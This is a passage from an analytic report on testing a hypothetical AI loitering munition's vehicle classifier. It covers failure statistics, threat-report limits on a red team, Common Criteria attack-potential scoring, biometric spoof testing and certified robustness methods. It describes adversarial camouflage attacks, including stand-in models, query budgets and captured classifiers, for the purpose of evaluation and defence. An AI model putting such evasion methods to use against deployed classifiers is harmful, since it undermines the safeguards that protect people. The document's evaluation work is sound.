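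The nuclear rules also treat accident and attack partly together. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) defines safety and security separately, but it bars officials from deciding about one without considering the effect on the other. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2009), an order now archived, went further in one of its standards, which required controls that prevent unintended detonation "given an adverse environment or unauthorized act". When a control works whatever the cause, it matters less whether the cause is classed as an accident or an attack. For the munition, an operator who must confirm each target might catch some mistakes of both kinds.

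Civilian engineers have often handled safety and security under separate standards. For cars, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, while ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity. A sticker on a stop sign fits neither standard well, because no component has broken and nobody has hacked the car. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend PAS 11281, a British code of practice on how security affects safety in connected vehicles. They argue that systems "are not safe if they are not secure", and that developers should consider the two together at every stage.

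### What sorting errors do

Suppose that camouflaged vehicles appear in 20% of scenes in the theatre. The classifier fails in 15% of those scenes and in 0.2% of the others, so its natural failure rate is

$$0.80 \times 0.002 + 0.20 \times 0.15 = 3.16\%,$$

about three times the 1% limit. If the statisticians leave camouflage to the attack analysts, the classifier has a 55% chance of passing the 299-trial test. With camouflage in the sample, its chance would be less than one in 10,000. If the attack analysts leave camouflage out too, nobody will find the problem until the munition is in combat.

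Suppose instead that both teams include camouflage. In 1,000 scenes, the classifier would misread about 30 camouflaged vehicles and classify the other 170 correctly. The statisticians would report the 30 errors as natural failures and the attack analysts would report them as successful evasions, so a reader who added the totals would count 60 failures and think the weapon worse than it is. The 170 correct classifications would also be counted twice, as evidence of both reliability and resistance to attack, which would make the weapon look better than it is. To prevent gaps and double counting, the teams have to assign each condition to exactly one claim.

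A condition can also end up under the wrong claim. If analysts assume that the attacker can produce thick fog at will, the attacker will defeat the classifier in nearly every scene and $p_A$ will approach 100%. Analysts then couldn't tell from $p_A$ whether painted patterns are a serious problem. Statisticians can make the opposite error by treating a new enemy tactic as natural variation and sampling it at its old frequency, so that it hardly appears in the test.

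### The enemy who waits for bad weather

An enemy can exploit natural conditions without creating them. If enemy commanders learn that the classifier in the earlier example does badly in snow at dusk and move their vehicles only in those conditions, its failure rate rises from 1.19% to 20%. Testers could have sampled all of these scenes, but the enemy has changed how often they occur, so this counts as an attack if the line is drawn by frequency.

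The enemy might also create difficult conditions for the munition, by parking among civilian trucks or placing a decoy so that the munition approaches with its camera facing the sun. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, told the CSIS panel that enemies attacking US forces with drones use terrain, buildings and the civilian population to their advantage.

The formula for $p_A$ may not account for an enemy who waits for favorable weather or light, because it includes changes to a scene but not the choice of a different one. Analysts can correct this by including in $A(x)$ the same vehicle in any weather and light that the enemy could plausibly wait for. They can then measure the failure rate $p_c$ in each condition $c$ with ordinary random trials. An enemy who can pick the condition, but not the exact scene, can raise the overall failure rate to $\max_c p_c$.

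To put an upper bound on the highest failure rate across conditions, testers have to sample each condition separately. With ten conditions, 299 trials without a failure in each would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% in all ten. A claim about all ten needs no more trials per condition than a claim about one, because a classifier that is bad in one condition still has to pass the test for that condition. But the total is 2,990 trials, and even a classifier that fails in 0.1% of scenes in every condition has only a 5% chance of completing them without a failure.

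A looser limit requires far fewer trials. With 29 clean trials in each listed condition, 290 in all, testers could claim a failure rate below 10% in every one. The classifier that fails in 20% of scenes with snow at dusk would have about a 0.15% chance of passing. But the limit covers only the listed conditions, and an enemy might find a narrower one, such as snow at dusk beside a pine forest, where the classifier does worse.

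Waiting also limits the enemy. An army that moves only in snow at dusk gives up most of its opportunities to move, and the buyer may decide that a weapon is worth having if it keeps enemy vehicles parked the rest of the time.

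## Can intelligence assessments set the attacker to plan for?

Intelligence assessments can only partly set the attacker to plan for. Analysts can tell a weapon programme what equipment an enemy owns, what it has captured and how its units behave. The bounded-attacker claim depends on limits that a tester can impose on a red team, such as how many times it may query the classifier. US rules have a procedure for getting intelligence into a programme, but they leave the programme to translate that intelligence into limits.

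### From the threat report to the test plan

The main document is the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat report, which describes the enemy capabilities a weapon will probably face. According to AcqNotes' *Validated Online Lifecycle Threat*, a reference page on defense acquisition, the military services and other defense components write these reports. The Defense Intelligence Agency validates them for the largest programmes, and the components validate their own for the rest. A cheap loitering munition would probably fall in the second group, so the service buying it would also write and approve the description of the threat the weapon has to beat.

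The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2020), the instruction that governs this process, requires planners to look at least ten years beyond when a weapon first becomes operational. For a munition due in 2028, they would have to consider the enemy it could face through at least 2038.

The instruction also directs programme staff to concentrate on critical intelligence parameters. These are, roughly, thresholds in enemy capability beyond which the weapon might no longer do its job. For a missile, one might be the range at which enemy radar can detect it. The services have to track the enemy's progress and fund upgrades before the enemy reaches a threshold. If the enemy reaches it first, the programme manager convenes a Configuration Steering Board, which considers changes to the weapon, to decide how to respond. The instruction doesn't cancel earlier test results or suspend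 the weapon's approval in the meantime.

In January 2026, the Pentagon replaced the requirements process that the instruction relies on, according to the Defense Acquisition University's log of policy changes. The log lists no newer version of the instruction itself. Officials also planned to revise the weapon-testing policies by the end of 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

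Testers first use the threat report in a mission-based risk assessment, which combines the intelligence with a description of the weapon, its mission and the points at which an enemy could interfere with it. The assessment must produce attack scenarios and recommendations for testing. Testers then write a test strategy. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) requires the strategy to describe and justify the threats that testers will use, citing the threat report or an equivalent. The risk assessment must include threats unique to AI components. The strategy also draws on a separate document that estimates how often the weapon will operate in each mode, which is a natural starting point for the operational profile.

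Department of Defense Manual 5000.99, which governs survivability and lethality testing, requires operational testers to represent the enemy's "most likely and most dangerous validated courses of action". Where intelligence lacks detail about a specific threat, the risk assessment should cover families of similar threats. That helps with the munition, because coverings that change a vehicle's appearance are a usable family even if nobody knows what the next covering will be.

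However, the manual's categories can split a single attack. Enemy countermeasures that reduce a weapon's effect come under lethality, while attacks on its software come under survivability. An enemy who copies the classifier from a captured munition and then paints tank roofs to fool it has done both. If separate groups test for each, the survivability testers may conclude that a stolen classifier doesn't stop the munition from flying, and the lethality testers may try only paint schemes designed without access to the classifier.

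### Limits for the vehicle classifier

Suppose the threat report on the invented munition says that the enemy has recovered crashed munitions of an earlier type, that its universities do good work in computer vision, and that its supply units can issue printed covers to a brigade within a month. A red team couldn't start work from this. It would need something like the following, with one column for an enemy who only watches from outside and another for an enemy who has captured a working munition:

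| Limit | Outside observer | Enemy with a captured munition |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | None, but can train a stand-in on its own pictures | Full copy, including the trained parameters |
| Trial queries in 30 days | 20 | About 26 million |
| Control over the scene | Covers on up to half of each vehicle's visible surface, and a free choice of parking place and hour | The same |
| Equipment | Paint, printed fabric, plywood and a few commercial graphics processors | The same |
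| Preparation time | 30 days | 30 days |

The attacker's access limits how many queries it can make. An outside observer learns something only when a munition flies over a prepared vehicle and either dives or doesn't, so if that happens 20 times in a month, the enemy gets 20 results. With a captured processor that classifies ten images a second, the enemy could get 864,000 results a day.

If each new pattern has probability $r$ of fooling the classifier, the chance of finding at least one that works in $q$ independent trials is

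$$1-(1-r)^q.$$

With $r$ at 1%, an enemy has an 18% chance of success in 20 trials and is almost certain to succeed in 1,000, which take under two minutes on the captured processor. The processor gives somewhat less advantage in the field, because a pattern that works on it in a laboratory may still fail on a muddy tank. A test plan that compromised on a limit of 1,000 queries would match neither enemy, because it allows far more than the 20 trials available without the processor and far fewer than the processor makes possible.

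The Department of Defense already requires cyber testers to vary the attacker's starting access. They must test an attacker with no access, one with both physical and virtual access, and one with virtual access only, unless a condition doesn't apply to the system. For the munition, the attacker with virtual access only could be a hacker who steals the trained parameters from the contractor. Testers can simulate the theft with a "white card", an event that replaces a step too expensive or impractical to carry out live, as long as they report it. In Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense tells test organisations to help write contracts that give them access to trained parameters, so an evaluator should be able to give the red team a copy.

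Other rows are harder to fill. The acquisition intelligence instruction requires an analysis of how an enemy could reverse-engineer the weapon, which bears on access. The threat report should help with equipment. But people who know tanks need to judge how much of a tank a crew will cover before the covers get in the way of fighting. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends early and continuing dialogue between programme offices, testers and operators about performance metrics, and they could settle limits like this one in the same meetings.

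Suppose the 40% ceiling from the earlier example holds for the outside observer, but analysts can guarantee only an 85% ceiling against an enemy with a captured munition. The programme should report both. Officials can then see how much depends on keeping the munition out of enemy hands, and intelligence analysts can focus on the narrower question of whether the enemy has one. Capture of a working munition would be a sensible critical intelligence parameter.

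Mistakes in the bound are not symmetrical. If $A_1(x)$ is the set of scenes the analysts thought the attacker could produce, and $A_2(x)$ adds a technique they missed, then $A_1(x) \subseteq A_2(x)$ and

$$p_{A_1} \le p_{A_2}.$$

If the threat report leaves out something the attacker can do, the real attacker has every option in the report plus the missing one. The omission can therefore make the bounded-attacker claim too optimistic, but never too pessimistic.

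### What intelligence tends to miss

Military intelligence is best at describing equipment. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2016) gives radar signatures as an example of the technical intelligence that weapon programmes use. Manual 5000.99 is likewise more detailed about electronic attack than about attacks on AI. For electronic attack, it requires testers to report how strong a jamming signal must be, relative to the real one, before it harms a receiver, and how long that takes. For AI, its list of attack surfaces has two short entries, which tell testers to consider adversarial attacks on AI and data, such as poisoning, and susceptibility to "altered analytics and other attacks". Jammers are also easier to observe, because they are built in factories, have antennas and emit signals that others can record. Software for designing deceptive patterns fits on a laptop, and there may be no visible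 sign of it until tanks appear under patterned covers.

A lack of reports therefore means less for software than for hardware. Let $h$ be the analysts' initial probability that the enemy has a capability, and $d$ the chance that they would have heard about it if so. If they hear nothing, and false reports are negligible, the probability becomes

$$\frac{h(1-d)}{1-hd}.$$

If analysts think a unit is 50% likely to exist and then see no sign of it, how far that probability should fall depends on how often they would notice such a unit. It falls to about 5% for a new tank regiment that they would notice 95% of the time, but only to 44% for a pattern-design team that they would notice 20% of the time. A threat report that lists only confirmed capabilities would leave out both, although the team is nearly as likely to exist as not. The omission can also affect security, because under the Department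 of Defense's cybersecurity rules for acquisition, protective controls are a targeted response to threats named in the threat report or its equivalent. If the report doesn't mention theft of the classifier, the programme may do less to prevent it.

Secrecy makes such omissions harder to catch. Even the Defense Intelligence Agency documents that define critical intelligence parameters are on a network for secret material. Many of the people who know the most about fooling image classifiers work at universities without security clearances, so they can't see a programme's limits on the attacker or point out an easy attack that those limits leave out. The programme could show them the limits without the intelligence behind them. A limit such as "twenty yes-or-no answers and 30 days" doesn't identify a source, though it may still reveal what the US believes the enemy can do.

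The ten-year forecast is also much harder for software. An enemy needs years to design and build a new radar, so analysts have a reasonable chance of predicting it. An analyst writing in 2016 about the threat in 2026 would have had to foresee AI agents that write attack software. Programmes must update the risk assessment at each acquisition decision and during the weapon's service life, but an enemy could change its software methods between updates.

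### RAND's doubts about battlefield attacks

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, concluded that adversarial attacks pose less risk to military systems than the academic literature implies. Their report, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), examined attacks designed to hide objects from detection algorithms. They argued that many such attacks would be impractical in the field, because the attacker needs detailed knowledge of the target system and a realistic way to get the altered input in front of its sensors. They added that older methods of hiding things were often cheaper and more effective, and that designers could reduce the risk further by combining different kinds of sensor.

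Schuyler Moore's remark about tyres on aircraft wings fits this view fairly well, but it's a poor reason to worry less about the munition. If tyres and netting work better than computer-designed patterns, a red team that tries only the patterns is testing the weaker attack.

The argument about knowledge is also weaker now than in 2022, when an enemy needed specialists to train a stand-in model and optimise a pattern against it. AI coding agents can now do much of that programming, and if the contractor built the classifier on a published vision model, the enemy can download the same one. Printing a cover that works in rain and from a steep angle remains difficult. The study's conclusion was also about hidden objects, so it offers little reassurance about an enemy who makes a civilian truck look like a military one.

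### Planning against a defined attacker

Nuclear security deals with a similar problem by describing the attacker separately from any forecast. The operator of a US nuclear power plant has to defend it against a design basis threat, a group of attackers that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes in its regulations. They are well trained, willing to die, and know which equipment to destroy. They may have automatic weapons, explosives, a vehicle bomb and help from an insider, and they may also attack the plant's computers. The regulation doesn't give the probability of such an attack, but the operator has to show that the plant's defences would work if one happened. Mock attackers test the guards at least once every three years.

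The bounded-attacker claim has the same conditional form. In both cases, intelligence informs the description of the attacker, but someone with authority has to fix it. After that, a programme can't excuse a bad red-team result by arguing that the enemy probably won't try that attack. The nuclear rules also show how to separate public information from secret details. The public regulation lists the kinds of attacker and weapon, while details such as the number of attackers stay restricted. A munition programme could similarly publish that it had tested against printed covers and a stolen classifier, but keep the query counts and ceilings secret.

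Those who set a fixed description of the attacker may be tempted to choose one that is easy to defend against. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office found that Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff had changed parts of a draft threat after hearing from the nuclear industry. The auditors said this gave the appearance that the changes reflected what the industry thought feasible to defend against rather than the threat itself. A service that validates the threat report for its own munition could face the same suspicion, and using an outside validator would be an inexpensive remedy.

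Nuclear plant operators don't have to design against attack by an enemy state, because national defense is the government's job. That exemption doesn't carry over to the munition, whose most likely attacker is an enemy state. If that state's capabilities exceed the bound, the army that fielded the weapon has no stronger protector to turn to.

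## Can an attacker's effort be rated, as in security certification?

For decades, security laboratories have rated how much effort an attack takes, and a weapon programme could use their method to specify an attacker bound. The laboratories work under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products such as smartcards and network equipment. The developer states what the product protects and how strong an attacker it should withstand. A laboratory then tries to break the product's security. If it finds nothing that such an attacker could exploit, a national body can issue a certificate, which other member countries generally recognise.

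### Points for effort

Evaluators call an attacker's combined means "attack potential". In Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), their manual, it depends on five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight and 4 for up to a month; then 3 more for each extra month up to four months, and 2 more for each month after that, to a maximum of 19 beyond six months |
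| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited or unnecessary 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-built 7, several custom-built kinds 9 |

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, working out the attack and carrying it out. Expertise means general skill, while knowledge of the product means what the attacker knows about this particular design. The window of opportunity is the access the attack needs. It is "easy" if the attacker needs less than a day of access and fewer than ten copies of the product, and "difficult" if they need at least a month of access or at least 100 copies. An attack that needs more access than anyone could get doesn't count as exploitable.

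Evaluators add up the points, and the total places the attack in a class. The class determines which of five vulnerability-analysis levels, VAN.1 to VAN.5, the product fails if the attack succeeds:

| Points | Class of attack | Levels the product fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | All five |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | VAN.3, VAN.4 and VAN.5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | VAN.4 and VAN.5 |
| 20–24 | High | VAN.5 |
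| 25 or more | Beyond High | None |

A single successful attack is enough to fail a product. Higher levels also require a more thorough search. At VAN.1, evaluators mostly search public sources for known weaknesses, but at VAN.4 and VAN.5 they examine the design documents using a method planned in advance.

The 2022 manual describes these values as "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators adjust them for a particular technology. A new edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), makes the annex on vulnerability assessment binding instead of advisory.

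### One printed cover, scored twice

Suppose an enemy team without a captured munition wants a printed cover that makes the classifier overlook a military vehicle. The team trains a stand-in model, designs a pattern against it, and spends three weeks watching how 20 munitions react to covered vehicles. Once it has a pattern that works, it sends a print file and fitting instructions to every supply depot. The two stages score very differently:

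| Factor | Designing the first cover | Reusing the design |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | One month: 4 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted documents: 3 | None beyond the instructions: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 20 munitions in three weeks: 4 | No earlier access needed: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised software: 4 | Ordinary fabric printer: 0 |
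| **Total** | **21 (High)** | **1 (Basic)** |

Before the team packaged the attack, the classifier would have failed only at VAN.5. Now it fails at every level, although nothing in the munition has changed. The result doesn't depend on fine judgements, because the second total would still be only 5 if the printer counted as specialised equipment. For comparison, Common Criteria also gives one point to guessing a four-digit passcode at an unguarded terminal, which takes about 42 hours on average.

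The manual allows for such drops, noting that others may create attack tools that need little skill and distribute them freely. When evaluators certify a combination of already certified products, they must reopen a known weakness if the effort needed to exploit it has fallen significantly. AI can also lower the first score. If a coding agent let a merely proficient engineer do the expert's work, the design stage would score 18, which is Moderate.

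Smartcard evaluators rate the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a set of slides from an industry body for secure devices, compares the smartcard rating table with the general one. On the smartcard table, more than four months' work earns 6 points if it is needed to find the attack and 10 if it is needed to carry it out. An attack that takes that long every time therefore rates as harder than one that took that long only to develop. The slides also describe the scaling of attacks as "catastrophic".

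An army at war has the same problem, since the enemy state develops the design once and hundreds of crews can reuse it. A munition programme should report both totals, and officials should rely on the lower one as soon as a design could be in circulation.

### What a certificate claims

A VAN.4 certificate covers one version of a product, set up and used in a stated way. It means evaluators looked for weaknesses and found none that an attacker with Moderate or lower attack potential could exploit. They may know of weaknesses that only a stronger attacker could exploit, which they report as residual vulnerabilities.

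The list of residual weaknesses can be short. According to FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from the Swedish certification scheme, evaluators need to report only those in the next class up, because they typically won't recognise much harder ones. At VAN.2, for example, they don't have to report a weakness that takes a Moderate attacker to exploit.

The evaluators may have missed an attack, so the certificate isn't a mathematical proof. A proof would have to cover every permitted change to the input, including changes nobody thought of.

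The certificate also doesn't give a failure rate. The points measure the effort behind an attack, and the basic model leaves out luck, although evaluators can use an attack's reliance on luck to justify a different rating. This works well enough for a stolen encryption key, which the attacker either has or doesn't. But a printed cover might score 21 whether it fools the classifier in 5% of scenes or in 60%. If a single misread vehicle counted as a successful attack, probably no classifier would pass. The munition's buyer would have to set a tolerable success rate for each class of attack, because the general scheme doesn't provide one.

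Adding up the points also hides what kind of attacker they describe. An untrained person who needs six months scores 17, and so does a team of experts from several fields who need two weeks, restricted documents and a moderate window of opportunity. A measure that stops one may do nothing against the other. *RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring attacks on machine learning in autonomous vehicles, uses four separate values because no single one can represent the attacker's effort. Common Criteria developers may also specify individual factors instead of a class. That would suit the munition better, since a red team would learn more from a limit of 20 observations than from the word "Moderate".

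### How biometric testers use both kinds of evidence

A scheme already in use for fingerprint and face recognition combines random error rates with tests against deliberate deception. Testers use samples of ordinary users to estimate how often the system mistakes a stranger for the owner (a false match) and how often it turns the owner away (a false rejection). They also run presentation attacks, in which someone shows the sensor a fake such as a silicone fingerprint, a mask or a video. Like the printed cover, these attacks reach the software through its sensor and don't require breaking into the software.

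The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for passwordless login, certifies biometric products on this basis. Its face-verification programme requires at least 10,000 test verifications, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie biometric IDV certification program*. If 10,000 independent attempts by strangers produced no false match, the false-match rate would be at most about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.0.1* (2024) has separate reporting rules for ordinary errors and for fakes, and sorts the types of fake by attack potential.

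The tolerated rates are much higher for fakes than for strangers. The change log in FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025) records a 5% limit on false rejections, adopted in 2020. In 2021 the alliance limited the share of fakes accepted to 15% for its first level and 7% for its second, and cut the number of people enrolled for these tests from 25 to 15. It replaced the first level with a new framework in 2022 and added deepfake video in 2023. The limits were looser in FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2018), which required most types of fake to succeed less than 20% of the time and every type less than 50%.

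The separate limit on every type matters because an average can hide one very effective fake. iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022) describes a commercial laboratory's test for more elaborate fakes. The test used 10 people, five types of fake with up to $300 of material for each, and 750 presentations. The product passed if no more than 1% of presentations succeeded, which allows seven successes. If the laboratory spread its presentations evenly and applied the limit to the total, all seven could come from one type of mask. That mask would then have succeeded in 4.7% of its 150 presentations, and an attacker who knew the results would use it.

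Even 150 presentations amount to fewer than 150 independent trials if one person wears the same mask 15 times. More importantly, the rate covers only the kinds of fake that the laboratory made. Testers can partly compensate by trying more kinds, and a draft ISO/IEC standard raises the recommended minimum for mobile devices from three to six.

Common Criteria documents have also combined the two kinds of evidence. Biometric iTC's *SD BIO v1.1*, a supporting document for evaluators, uses a false-match rate, a false-rejection rate and a rate of accepted fakes. A Czech database of product standards, nlfnorm.cz, lists a further measure, the acceptance rate for fakes "at the given attack potential". This measure combines how hard the attack is with how often it works, and the vehicle classifier needs the same combination.

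### Applying the method to the munition

A biometric-style report on the munition would list types of deception, such as printed covers, added panels and decoys. For each one it would give the effort needed to design and to reuse it, and how often it fools the classifier. If a printed cover succeeded in 6 of 30 independent trials, testers could claim with 95% statistical confidence that this design works less than 36% of the time. That result is consistent with the 40% ceiling in the bounded-attacker claim, but no attack result can establish that ceiling.

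The success rates tolerated for fakes on phones can't simply be applied to munitions. The 2018 FIDO requirements limited users to five attempts. If a fake succeeds 7% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about 30%. A tank crew usually gets only one attempt, because the munition destroys the tank if the cover fails. But an enemy with 500 tanks can use a successful design on all of them, whereas a fake face imitates only one phone owner.

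Some of the points don't fit a weapon either. An enemy who studies a captured munition for a month needs a month of access, which counts as "difficult" and earns 10 points. But an enemy who already has the munition can study it without being caught, so an evaluator could reasonably call the access unlimited and award no points. Ten points can move an attack by two classes. The certifying authority would have to decide which rating applies before testing, or two laboratories could rate the same attack differently.

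Rating the attacker's knowledge of the product is a bigger problem. Under the general table, an attack gets 11 points if it requires information known to only a few people, and a classifier's trained parameters could qualify. But patterns designed against one image classifier often fool another trained on similar pictures, so an attacker may be able to use a public model as the stand-in and need no secret information. The resulting cover will probably work less often than one designed with the real parameters, but the attack would score 11 points lower.

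This carry-over also makes updates a weaker defence. Retraining the classifier might not break a circulating pattern if the new version learned from mostly the same pictures. Testers should keep every successful cover and try it again on each new version. They should also try covers that other people designed against public models, since the enemy can get those for free.

### Extending the Common Criteria to AI

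Standards bodies are working on a version of the points table for image recognition. The proposal, BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, starts from the volume of public material that evaluators must search for possible attacks. From 2022 to 2024, about 2,750 research papers had "adversarial attacks" in their titles, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. A suitable table would let a laboratory set aside attacks that need more effort than the class of attacker it is testing against could make.

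The proposal would restate the five factors in terms that machine-learning researchers use, such as access to the model, computing time, number of queries and how noticeable the change is. It then matches attacks to three levels of risk:

- **Low risk**, such as personal use without security consequences: attackers who know little about the product and don't train a model of their own.
- **Significant risk**, such as an automated shop checkout: physical attacks that researchers have demonstrated in the real world.
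- **High risk**, such as autonomous driving: attackers who know everything about the model, including its training data and defences, and who can make digital attacks work under real lighting and camera angles.

A weapon would belong in the high-risk group, so its evaluators would give the red team full access to the model, as an enemy would have with a captured munition. The reasoning behind the low-risk group is less convincing, since training a stand-in model no longer takes much expertise. How noticeable a change is also matters less on a battlefield than in a shop, because a strange-looking cover is a problem for a tank crew only if a human operator checks the image before the munition attacks.

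The proposed standard was still a working draft in March 2026, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG3 Liaison Statement to CCUF Nurnberg March 2026* (2026). The same committee is studying whether the scheme's idea of a product with fixed boundaries suits AI. A companion project, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, would add AI-specific notes to the existing evaluation rules. ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026) describes a working group on similar methods that the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI has had since 2025.

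None of this gives a weapon programme a finished table. In ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the summary of an October 2026 conference talk, the editor of the image-recognition standard said that a team was still developing attack scenarios and that trying the ratings on a model product was a possible future project. Until someone tries them, a munition programme could use the five factors as headings for its attacker bound but would have to set and defend its own point values.

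## What does a certified robustness bound prove?

A robustness certificate proves that no change within a stated limit can alter a model's output for a particular input. Certificates can therefore provide an upper bound on how often attacks succeed, which the bounded-attacker claim needs and red-team results can't give. But most published certificates cover only changes much smaller than those a coat of paint would make.

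Let $x$ be an image, written as a list of pixel values, and let $\delta$ be a list of changes to those values. For a classifier $f$ and a limit $\varepsilon$, the certificate states that

$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\|\delta\|$ is the size of the change. Analysts usually measure size in one of two ways. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single value, so a limit of 2/255 lets the attacker alter every value in the image by up to 2 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It limits the total, which the attacker can spend on a few pixels or spread thinly over many.

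The certificate guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same under the permitted changes. If the classifier mistakes a bus for a tank and no permitted change changes that answer, analysts could certify the mistake. Testers should therefore count a scene as a success only if the classifier labels it correctly and they can certify that label.

### Bounds and search

Bound propagation calculates how far each value inside the network can move when the input changes within the allowed limit. A classifier gives every class a score and picks the highest. The margin is the right class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. If the margin stays above zero for every allowed change to the input, the classifier's answer stays the same.

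Take a toy network with one input, $z$, which the attacker can set anywhere from −1 to 1. Its margin is

$$1.5-\max(0,z)-\max(0,-z).$$

1. **Bound.** Each of the two "max" terms lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting both at their highest gives a margin of −0.5, so the analysts have proved nothing yet. They haven't found an attack either, because the two terms can't both be 1 at once.
2. **Branch.** They split the range at zero. When $z$ is positive, the second term is 0 and the margin is at least 0.5. When $z$ is negative, the first term is 0 and the margin is again at least 0.5.
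3. **Conclude.** The margin is positive in both halves, so no permitted input changes the answer.

In a real network, the verifier keeps splitting any branch whose bound is still negative, while looking for an actual input change that flips the network's answer. It stops when it finds a proof or a counterexample, or when it reaches the time limit. The number of branches can double with each round of splitting, so the verifier often runs out of time on large networks.

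*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools combine these two ideas. The winner, α,β-CROWN, replaces fixed ranges with sloping lines, which take into account that two terms depend on the same input. In the toy network, such lines give the correct minimum of 0.5 without splitting. In larger networks the lines also leave gaps, so the tool adjusts their slopes and then branches.

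### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing avoids looking inside the network. As Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, describes it, the method replaces a single classification with an average over randomly disturbed copies of the input. It has four steps:

1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the normally distributed noise that will be added to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.
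2. Classify many noisy copies of the image and take the most common answer. This vote is a new, "smoothed" classifier, and the certificate applies only to it.
3. Use the counts to calculate $\pi_A$, a lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, and $\pi_B$, an upper limit on the probability of any other single answer. (Researchers usually write $p_A$ and $p_B$, but $p_A$ already stands for the failure rate under attack.)
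4. Calculate the radius

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(\pi_A)-\Phi^{-1}(\pi_B)\right).$$

Here $R$ is the Euclidean size below which no change can alter the vote. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.326 because 99% of the curve lies below 2.326 standard deviations above the mean. With $\sigma=0.5$, $\pi_A=0.99$ and $\pi_B=0.01$,

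$$R=0.25\times(2.326+2.326)\approx1.16.$$

A change of size $r$ shifts the distribution of noisy copies by $r/\sigma$ standard deviations. In the worst case, from which the formula is derived, this lowers the winner's probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\pi_A)-r/\sigma)$ and raises a rival's to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\pi_B)+r/\sigma)$. The two probabilities are equal when $r=R$, so no change smaller than $R$ can alter the winner.

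Testers estimate $\pi_A$ from a random sample of noisy copies. If 688 copies all get the same answer, the zero-failure formula gives 99.9% statistical confidence that $\pi_A$ is at least 0.99. This sampling is valid even against an enemy, because the enemy can't choose the noise that the testers draw.

Smoothing takes a lot of computation in flight, because the munition would have to classify many noisy copies of every image and take the most common result. A processor that classifies ten images a second would need ten seconds to classify 100 copies.

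A radius of 1.16 is also too small to cover turning a single black pixel white. That changes the pixel's red, green and blue values by 1 each, which is a Euclidean change of $\sqrt3$, or about 1.73.

### Certified scenes and failed attacks

A certificate applies to one image. Certified accuracy is the share of sampled images that the classifier labels correctly and analysts can certify. Accuracy under attack is the share that the classifier labels correctly and still labels correctly under every attack the testers tried. Reports sometimes call all three "robustness".

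Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, explain how the two shares relate to the quantity that matters, the share of images for which no successful attack exists. Nobody can calculate this by checking every possibility, since even a small picture of a handwritten digit can have more than $10^{200}$ permitted variants. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on it, because some images may be safe although nobody can prove it. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit, because a better attack might succeed where the testers failed. In terms of failures on the same set of scenes,

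$$\text{share broken by attacks}\;\le\;p_A\;\le\;\text{share not certified},$$

provided that the certificate covers every change the attacker bound allows. Only the right-hand side can support a ceiling, and researchers have often broken defences that survived earlier attacks.

Results for one model in the 2026 competition show both limits. The model sorts small colour pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten classes, and it classifies 83.54% of 10,000 test pictures correctly when there is no attack. The verifier certified 66.04% of the pictures against changes of up to 2/255 per colour value. The remaining 33.96% consists of 16.46% that the model got wrong without an attack, 6.58% on which the verifier ran out of time, and 10.92% for which it presumably found damaging changes. The true failure rate on these pictures under attacks of this size is therefore between about 27.4%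 and 34.0%.

Certified accuracy is an estimate from a sample. With 10,000 pictures, the 95% confidence interval around 66.04% runs from about 65.1% to 67.0%. A weapon programme would probably have far fewer scenes. The munition's testers would have to certify at least 194 of 299 random scenes to claim with 95% confidence that attackers can succeed in at most 40% of scenes. That leaves 105 scenes, or 35%, uncertified, and the gap between 35% and 40% allows for sampling error.

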